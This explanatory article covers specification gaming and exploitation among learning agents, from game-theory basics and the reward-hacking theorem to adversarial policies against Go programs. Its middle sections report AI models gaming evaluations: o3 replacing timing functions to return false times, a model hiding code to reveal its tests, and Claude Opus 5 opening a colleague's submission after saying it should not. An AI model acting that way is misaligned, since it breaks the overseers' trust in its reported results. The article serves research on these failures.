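# Specification gaming among several learning agents: what a task reward leaves out

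## Rewards, policies and games: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts becomes more likely to take the actions that brought higher scores. Engineers have used it to build programs that play chess and Go, to teach robots to walk and, more recently, to train large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to carry out tasks on their own. A well-known failure of the method is specification gaming, in which a program scores high without producing the result its designer intended.

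In the simplest examples of that failure, one program faces one task. The problem is more complicated when there are other agents, which may be programs, firms or people. They gain or lose by what the program does, and they change their own behaviour in response. If the score measures only the program's own success, it leaves out the effects on them.

### One agent and its reward

The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and it can be positive, negative or zero. For example, a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office might receive +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to carry it back to the charger. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, such as "search while the battery is high, recharge when it is low". A policy can also involve chance, assigning a probability to each action.

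Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a can collected now and another collected two steps later are worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. An agent with γ near zero takes whatever reward is closest, and raising γ toward one makes it more patient. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

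In Q-learning, the agent estimates the return from each action in each situation. It corrects its estimates after every step and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods, which developers use to train language models, adjust the policy directly. They let the policy act, compare the return with an average, and make actions that led to above-average returns more likely. In both kinds of training, only the reward distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

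A task reward scores only an agent's own success at its assigned task. The can robot's reward is a task reward, so if the robot blocks a corridor while searching, neither the +1 nor the −3 changes.

### From one agent to several

A lone robot is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. The rule stays the same while the agent learns. Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that under this assumption other agents "can only be part of the environment", so their behaviour has to be fixed, and he called this view solipsistic.

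The single-agent model no longer holds when a second robot collects cans in the same place, because it takes cans the first robot could have collected. If the second robot also learns, its behavior changes, so a route that worked well for the first robot on Monday may work poorly by Friday.

Littman's remedy was the Markov game, or stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953. Each agent in a Markov game has its own set of actions and its own reward. At each step all agents act, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on all their actions. Agent i's reward is rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), where s is the state and a₁, …, aₙ are the agents' actions. Its expected return is Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), where π₁, …, πₙ are the agents' policies. Agent i's return therefore depends on the other agents' policies. The designer can also make rᵢ include the other agents' rewards, but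 a task reward leaves them out.

Developers often train agents without modeling the problem as a Markov game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) observes that modern agents are still trained from a single-agent perspective, with the rest of the world treated as a fixed environment. When several agents share an environment and each learns this way from its own reward, the result is naive multi-agent training. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) explains that each agent's environment then keeps changing for no reason visible to it, because the other agents are also learning.

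### Best responses and equilibria

If the policies of all the other agents are fixed, a Markov game becomes an ordinary one-agent problem. The policy that earns the agent the most reward in that problem is its best response. Training against opponents that do not change is therefore a search for a best response, and Littman's paper has an early example.

Littman built a two-player football game on a grid of four squares by five. One agent learned the game by Q-learning against an opponent that moved at random, and another learned against a second Q-learner of the same design. Both won more than 99% of their games against a random player. Against a simple hand-written player, the first won 26.1% and the second 76.3%, a difference Littman put down largely to luck. He then froze both policies and trained a new challenger against each. The frozen policies won no games, because they always made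 the same move in the same situation, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence, which the challengers found. Two other policies, trained to prepare for the worst possible opponent, won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers.

A single agent in a Markov decision process always has a policy that does at least as well as any other. Many Markov games have no such policy, because how well a policy does depends on the policies of the other agents.

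What if every agent plays a best response to all the rest at the same time? Then none of them can gain by changing alone, and the set of policies is a Nash equilibrium. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it in a note of barely two pages. One set of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first set earns the most that player can get against the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set that counters itself. For two agents, the pair of policies (σ₁, σ₂) is an equilibrium if

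J₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ J₁(π₁, σ₂) for every policy π₁ that agent 1 could switch to,

and the same holds for agent 2. The definition has hardly moved since. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) still uses it, as a joint policy from which no player can profit by deviating alone.

Nash proved that a game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the matching result for Markov games with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, and adds that the equilibrium may not be unique. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for any of the players.

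Having several equilibria matters only in some kinds of game. In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, and in its equilibrium each player picks each move a third of the time. Nash noted that in a two-player zero-sum game each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so the score doesn't depend on which one training reaches. A player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy is also guaranteed at least that expected payoff, whatever the opponent does.

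Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, and many of the famous successes of multi-agent research come from games like these. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) suggest that researchers may have focused on zero-sum games because they are convenient, since such games are rare among possible games and, they believe, in life. They cite a catalogue of 144 distinct games with two players and two possible moves each, classified by how each player ranks the four outcomes. In the overwhelming majority, the players have some interest in common. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by working together.

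Most games are general-sum, meaning that the total payoff depends on what the players do, so they can all gain or all lose. Which equilibrium they reach can matter a great deal. In the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs Leibo and colleagues use, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, and two who hunt hares get 1 each. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Each hunter's best response is to hunt whatever the other hunts, so hunting stag together and both hunting hares are equilibria, but the first gives each hunter four times as much. The choice matters less when drivers settle on the left or right side of the road, because either convention works as long as everyone follows the same one.

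### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous general-sum game. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell below is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
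| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 does better by defecting, whatever player 2 does. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is also better when player 1 is unsure what player 2 will do. If player 2 cooperates with probability p, player 1 earns an average of 3p by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, by defecting. The difference is 1 + p, which is always at least one point.

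Player 2 faces the same rewards. Defection is each player's best response to either move, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each player then receives 1, although each would have received 3 if both had cooperated.

Welfare here means the summed returns of all the parties counted. If only the two players count, it is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both defect. In the story that gives the game its name, the players are suspects under questioning, and they cooperate by keeping silent for each other's sake. Including the prosecutor's interests would change the totals.

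A game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if all do so, is a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues give a test for two-player games with two moves, and the payoffs above pass all of it:

- Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection (3 against 1).
- Mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector (3 against 0).
- Two rounds of mutual cooperation pay a player more than one round of exploiting the other and one of being the victim (6 against 5).
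- There is a motive to defect, which may be greed, because defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating (5 against 3), or fear, because defecting against a defector pays more than cooperating (1 against 0).

The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. The Stag Hunt has only fear, but it still meets Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. Their definition is a little wider than the everyday one, because a hunter who trusts the partner has no reason to defect.

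Social dilemmas can arise outside thought experiments and without malice. Piche and colleagues mention automated crawlers gathering training data for language models from small code-hosting websites. Each crawler gained by downloading more, but together they knocked some of the sites offline.

The calculation for the prisoner's dilemma assumes that the players meet only once. When the same players meet repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can put cooperation in each player's own interest.

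### The argument in four steps

These notions are enough to state an argument about what training on a task reward permits.

1. Training raises an agent's expected task reward.
2. Where other agents are present, that reward depends on what they do, so their weaknesses are a source of it.
3. The task reward carries no charge for the losses of the others.
4. It contains no statement of how the others will respond, or of which stable outcome the designer wants.

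Training on the task reward therefore does not stop an agent from exploiting others, meaning earning more reward at their expense by taking advantage of weaknesses in how they act.

Steps 3 and 4 concern separate omissions that people often confuse, and the prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. When player 1 defects against a cooperator, player 2 gets 0 instead of 3. The omission in step 3 is that player 1's payoff doesn't include those three lost points. Step 4 concerns whether player 2 will cooperate again tomorrow after today's treatment. An agent could predict player 2's reply perfectly and still give the lost points no weight, or it could count every lost point and still be quite wrong about the reply.

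The conclusion also doesn't imply that an agent will harm others whenever it is free to. An agent that loses no reward for harming others may still leave them alone, because harming them earns nothing or takes time away from the task. Evidence has to show when agents use this freedom, and one of Leibo and colleagues' experiments illustrates the kind of evidence needed. Two agents collected apples on a grid, at one point per apple. Each could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Neither agent gained or lost points for the hits themselves. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out, but kept the reward at one point per apple. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less often when apples were plentiful or removals were short.

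## Specification gaming: high reward without the intended result

Leibo and colleagues built their apple game to see what the agents would learn, so frequent firing was a finding and not a failure. Most designers, however, want a particular result and choose a reward they hope will produce it. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who gets good homework marks by copying another student's answers, when the teacher wanted the student to learn the material.

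### The boat race

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when researchers trained an agent on those points, assuming that a high score would reflect a well-run race.

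The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% higher, on average, than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues class the points for targets as reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps along the way so that it learns a task more easily. Shaping can change which policy is best. For example, the boat earns points every time it hits a target, so circling through three targets in the lagoon earns points on every lap.

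Potential-based shaping avoids this. Suppose the designer gives each position a number, Φ, that rises from 0 at the start to 100 at the finish, and rewards the agent with the change in Φ at every move. A boat that advances from 40 to 45 earns 5 points and loses them if it drifts back, so a full circle earns nothing. With a discount factor γ, the shaping reward for moving from position s to position s′ becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Adding this reward does not change which policy is best.

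### A flaw or a discovery

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised human experts and proved pivotal. In a different experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting the block was hard, so the arm flipped it over, which put its bottom face on top.

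Both programs found a solution that people had not expected, and both did well by their stated objectives. Move 37 helped AlphaGo win at Go, as its designers wanted, but the Lego researchers wanted a stack and didn't get one. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. To tell them apart, one has to know what the designer intended as well as the reward and the behaviour.

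The same behaviour can count as a success for one purpose and a failure for another. Researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms want to know which algorithm finds high scores, so for them exploiting a loophole is as good as any other way of scoring. Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming a good sign from that point of view.

This dependence on intention makes gaming hard to count. In *CheatBench*, a test of how often AI agents cheat, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent asked for a mathematical proof may reasonably look up an existing one, but that doing so is cheating if the request is part of a job interview. They also changed one sentence in the prompt of an earlier chess test. The original told agents to beat the best chess algorithms, and the new version asked them to show their chess ability with other players. Cheating fell sharply,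 so some agents in the original test may have taken any means of winning as allowed.

### Bugs, wrong goals and tampering

Specification gaming differs from an ordinary software bug because the training program works as written and the fault lies in the description of the task. A bug can still create the opportunity, as when a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because the simulator's physics allowed it. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem was a false assumption about the simulator, and that real tasks rest on assumptions too. For example, the designers of a traffic system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes.

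An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for reaching the exit, and every exit in training has a green door. It may learn to head for green doors rather than exits. If so, in a building where the green door leads to a cupboard, it will go to the cupboard and earn no reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) came across a related failure when they trained language models to reach a goal across an island drawn as a grid. Although the reward matched what the designers wanted, the smaller models treated water as the goal, probably because both ended the episode. Each step subtracted a point, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering for a long time, though far worse than reaching the goal, and training reinforced drowning.

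In both examples, the designer can detect the failure from the low reward. When an agent games its specification, the reward is high, so a designer who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong.

In reward tampering, the agent goes further than the boat did and changes the system that produces its score. OpenAI's o3 model did this in 2025 when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested it. In a timed task, o3 replaced the standard timing functions with its own code, which returned falsely short times, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. METR found some form of gaming in about 1–2% of o3's attempts.

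Researchers differ on whether to separate tampering from specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as a separate challenge because any objective has to exist somewhere, as a number in a computer or a preference in a person's head, and an agent may be able to alter it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, count tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward could in principle penalise it if the state of the environment records it. The difference affects the remedy, since describing the task more carefully doesn't help much if the agent can write its own score.

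### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues also gave what they present as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It uses two rewards. The true reward scores what the designer wants, and the proxy is the stand-in on which the agent trains. Write J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under each. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

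J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains no two policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. The "attic proxy" gives 1 point for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms. The "two-room proxy" gives 1 point each for a clean attic and a clean bedroom. The table compares three policies.

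| Policy | True reward | Attic proxy | Two-room proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C: always clean the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With only A and B available, switching from B to A raises the attic proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1, so the attic proxy is hackable. The two-room proxy is not hackable here because it gives A and B the same score, so switching between them never raises it.

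The two-room proxy ignores the kitchen but is still safe for every fixed choice of rooms. Any change that raises the proxy adds at least one clean room upstairs, worth a point to the owner, and loses at most the clean kitchen, also worth a point, so the owner never ends up worse off.

This guarantee fails for policy C, which involves chance. Switching from C to A raises the two-room proxy from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1.9 to 1, because the robot makes sure of the attic but gives up the kitchen.

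### The theorem and its conditions

Skalse and colleagues prove that the trouble is general. If a set of policies is rich enough, two rewards can be unhackable in only two ways:

- One of them is trivial, meaning that every policy in the set earns the same return.
- They are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the set in the same order.

"Rich enough" means that the set contains an open set of policies. Roughly, it must include some policy and every policy close to it, so that the agent can adjust all its action probabilities a little in any direction. Examples include the set of all policies, the set of policies that come within some fixed margin of the best proxy return, and the set of policies that nearly always choose one particular action. Ignoring bad policies, or very random ones, therefore doesn't avoid the result.

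The cleaning robot example shows why this is true. Let a, b and k be the probabilities that the robot cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen. Each policy is a point (a, b, k) in a cube. Its true return is a + b + k, and its return under the two-room proxy is a + b. Policies with equal true returns lie on a plane, and so do policies with equal proxy returns.

Two planes pass through any point inside the cube, one containing policies with the same proxy return as that point and the other containing policies with the same true return. If the planes tilt differently, they cross, and one of the wedges between them contains policies with a higher proxy return and a lower true return. A rich set has policies in every direction around the point, so some of them fall inside this wedge. The wedge vanishes only if the planes coincide and both returns rise in the same direction, in which case the two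 rewards rank all policies alike.

In a general environment, each coordinate is the discounted number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state. A policy's return is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so the same geometry applies. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on what happens at the current step. It assumes nothing else about how the environment responds to actions.

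With finitely many policies, by contrast, every true reward has at least one proxy that can't be hacked and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as two of the policies differ in how often they take some action in some state. The eight fixed choices of rooms form such a set of policies, and the two-room proxy is one such proxy.

### What training does

In a June 2026 study, Çağatan and Zhao examined failures that actually occur when language models train on a flawed reward, whereas the theorem concerns possible failures. They rewrote the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, as text. Some of these environments have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want.

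Before training, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored near the minimum, without the gap between observed and hidden reward that appeared later. Çağatan and Zhao then trained them on the observed reward. One environment imitates the boat race and pays the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow and ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

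In another environment, the agent could take a shortcut through a tile, where it lost points only if a supervisor was present. Under the hidden reward, the shortcut was a violation either way. The largest model ended with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25.

In a comparison environment, a lava field moved between training and testing, and the single reward matched the designers' aim. Training worked well there, which suggests that the flawed rewards at least partly caused the gaps elsewhere. They weren't the only cause, though. In the boat race, completing laps would have been the better policy overall, but the models found the back-and-forth trick immediately, and training entrenched it before they ever tried a full lap. In other environments, Çağatan and Zhao tried feedback on individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration, but these didn't solve the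 problem.

Perhaps the models just didn't know what the designers wanted, since the prompts didn't state the goal. Çağatan and Zhao tested this on a larger model, without further training. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. A related model that reasons at length before acting reached 48 without that instruction.

### What tests find in current models

Outside researchers can't repeat the training of the large commercial models, so they test the finished models for gaming. The score in such a test is not the reward the model was trained on, so a high rate of cheating shows how the model behaves after training, and only indirectly what the training rewarded.

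METR (2026) encountered specification gaming in June while measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass.

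Counting such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement.

Other tests have produced very different rates:

- In 2025 METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks but over 30% on research engineering, according to the summary in *Every Model Cheats* (2026).
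- The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs when it gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cybersecurity tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.
- Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted short cuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven agents to be reward hacking.
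- Phan and colleagues gave nine agents tasks in ten categories, most of them with a hidden opportunity to cheat. Overall rates ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.
- The security company Gray Swan reported rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in late 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

These percentages aren't directly comparable across tests, because each test has its own tasks, opportunities to cheat and definition of cheating. Comparisons within a test are more informative. In both of the last two tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had a low rate (11% and 4.1%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a high one (75% and 62.8%). The AI Security Institute concluded that how a developer trains a model strongly affects how often it cheats, and found no clear link between cheating and capability. However, Phan and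 colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, discovered fewer of the planted opportunities than newer models did and used fewer of those they discovered.

A model with a low overall cheating rate can still cheat often on one kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall rate of 11% in *CheatBench* but cheated in 62% of the mathematics tasks. The rate also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with Meta's own software and 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

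Misunderstanding can't explain all of this. In one of Phan and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its own ability. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at it, and then opened the file with its next command. Instructions only partly prevented such behavior. Prasad and colleagues cut the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points with prompts that stressed valid results. In *CheatBench*, reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially but did not end it.

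### Would a better reward fix it?

A sceptic can fairly reply that each of these cases is an ordinary mistake with an ordinary remedy. A boat rewarded for progress has no reason to circle. Flipping the red block earns nothing if the block must be the right way up and in line with the top of the blue one. Fixing the environment can also work. *Every Model Cheats* cites a benchmark in which closing off opportunities for exploits reduced them by 87.7%. Gaming rates as low as 0.8% also show that gaming isn't an unavoidable result of building capable models.

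Skalse and colleagues' theorem only partly answers the sceptic. A perfect fix is still possible, because the true reward is unhackable, as is any reward that ranks policies in the same order. But over a rich set of policies, the theorem rules out a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and ranks policies differently from the true reward. A repair can therefore remove one reversal and leave others, as happened when the two-room proxy replaced the attic proxy.

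The theorem also does not show whether training will find a reversal or how much harm one would do. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts two rewards as hackable even if the loss is tiny, or if the reversal depends on a policy that training is very unlikely to find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change while leaving the dishes dirty. They suggest that later work might ignore small losses or weigh each reversal by how likely training is to reach it.

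The sceptic's case therefore depends on experience, which supports it better for past failures than for future ones. The reward is easy to fix once someone has seen the boat circling, but until then the designer has to anticipate the problem. Krakovna and colleagues note that the false assumptions behind a task are often details nobody had considered. A better learning algorithm may also find a loophole that a weaker one missed, so a reward that worked well for years can fail after an upgrade.

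Skalse and colleagues also conclude that if a designer cares about things outside a narrow task, a reward that describes only that task is a proxy for those broader concerns and will be hackable over a rich set of policies. A task reward that omits other agents' losses is such a proxy whenever the designer cares what happens to those agents.

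## What it means for one agent to exploit another

A designer who cares about other agents may still be glad to see a program beat them at chess. People use the word "exploit" for that and also for swindling a pensioner, so it helps to separate three meanings:

- **Strategic exploitation** is earning more by playing to a weakness in another agent's policy, as a chess player does against someone who always defends one side of the board badly.
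- **Proxy exploitation** is gaining by manipulating the measure that another agent optimises or is judged by. If a search engine ranks shops by their reviews, a shop can do this by buying fake ones. David Manheim has classified the forms it takes when several agents are involved.
- **Unfair exploitation** is gaining from another agent in a way that wrongs it, by some stated standard of fairness.

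### Measuring a weakness

Game theorists have a measure of how open a strategy is to strategic exploitation. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value of the game to a player is that player's expected payoff in equilibrium. The exploitability of a strategy is how much more than this value an opponent can earn by playing a best response to it. In the notation of *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), the exploitability of player 1's strategy σ₁ is

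ε₁(σ₁) = b₂(σ₁) − v₂*,

where b₂(σ₁) is the most that player 2 can expect to earn against σ₁, and v₂* is the value of the game to player 2.

Suppose somebody plays rock-paper-scissors for a point a round, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The value of the game is 0. An opponent has three pure replies:

- Paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.
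- Rock beats scissors a quarter of the time and loses to paper a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.
- Scissors beats paper a quarter of the time and loses to rock half the time, so it earns 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4.

A mix of replies only earns an average of these numbers, so the best response is to play paper every time. The rock-lover's exploitability is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4, or about 25 points over a hundred rounds.

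Always playing paper loses every round to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors, so its exploitability is 1. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) therefore tracks both the gain against a particular opponent and the exploitability that comes with it. A more cautious exploiter might play paper in half the rounds and pick evenly at random in the rest. That halves both the gain, to 1/8, and the exploitability, to 1/2.

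For games with any number of players, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and either could get 5 by defecting, so the average is 2. Two defectors get only 1 each, but the average is 0 because neither could gain by switching.

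Nobody can compute a best response exactly in a game as large as Go. Researchers can train an attacker instead, and whatever it earns above the value of the game is a lower bound on its victim's exploitability. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that the training the attacker needs is also informative. Two programs could have the same exploitability even if one loses to a simple trick and the other only to a long and precise series of moves.

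### Attackers that cannot play

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers of this kind for simulated contests between two robots. The victims were policies that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which agents learn by competing against versions of themselves or each other. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim, as Littman had done with his football players. The attacker received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It trained for less than 3% as many steps as its victim.

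In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The trained attacker, playing the blocker, won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

A blocker that moved at random and another that lay limp each won less than 1% of the time, so not just any strange opponent could confuse the runner. The researchers then fed the runner a fixed, typical value for the blocker's position, so that it could no longer see what the blocker was doing. This blinded runner lost more often to the ordinary blocker (78% of the time) but beat the attacker in 99% of contests, so the attacker had been winning because of what the runner saw.

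The method didn't work everywhere. In a sumo contest, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of contests, but the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two victims. The attacker also did poorly in a version of the contest with four-legged robots.

These robots weren't very good at their sports, which may have made them easier to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested the same approach on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attacker trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

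The first attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained another attacker against the amended program. This one drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It also beat KataGo without the new rule:

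| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. In the games it lost, its estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before its stones were captured.

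Both attackers lose to human amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Since professionals also beat amateurs, no single ranking by skill can explain these results. The attackers won by exploiting a flaw in one opponent's play, and they received the same reward as they would have for playing well. The ring attack was not limited to one network. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

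### What defences achieved

Training the victim against its attacker helps against that attacker. Retraining the runner this way cut its attacker's win rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against the retrained runner, those attackers won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping it.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

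Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Training on ring positions.** A later KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 92% of games. Another found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones. After the developers had added more positions to the training, a further ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.
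- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker in the series did better against deep search, winning 42% at 65,536 visits.
- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues suspected that KataGo's network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, might be to blame. They trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker, even at 65,536 visits.

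*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a hybrid of the two network types. In 720 games from openings that already contained a ring, the hybrid lost to the original attacker 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% for a conventional network. This is good evidence that the hybrid resists a known attack, but it may not resist a new one, since Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well against known attackers and failed against new ones.

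The defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while under attack. None of the victims in these experiments could do so, which favours the attacker.

### Unfairness in a deal that helps both sides

Nobody wronged KataGo by beating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) makes the same point about chess: we don't condemn a player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. In the sense that interests most moral philosophers, exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them.

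Exploitation can be unfair even when it leaves both sides better off. Suppose a passer-by offers a hiker lost in the desert a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker would rather pay than die, and the seller would rather have the money than the bottle, so both are better off than if they made no deal. But the hiker is still worse off than under a fair deal.

An equal split of the gains is a poor standard for a fair deal. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, about 99.9% of the gains already go to the hiker, so by this standard the hiker is exploiting the seller.

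The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a different standard in 1996. He defined a fair price as what the goods would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or distress. The water would cost a few dollars in such a market, so charging $1,000 for it is exploitative. A fair price can reflect general scarcity and demand, but not one buyer's desperation.

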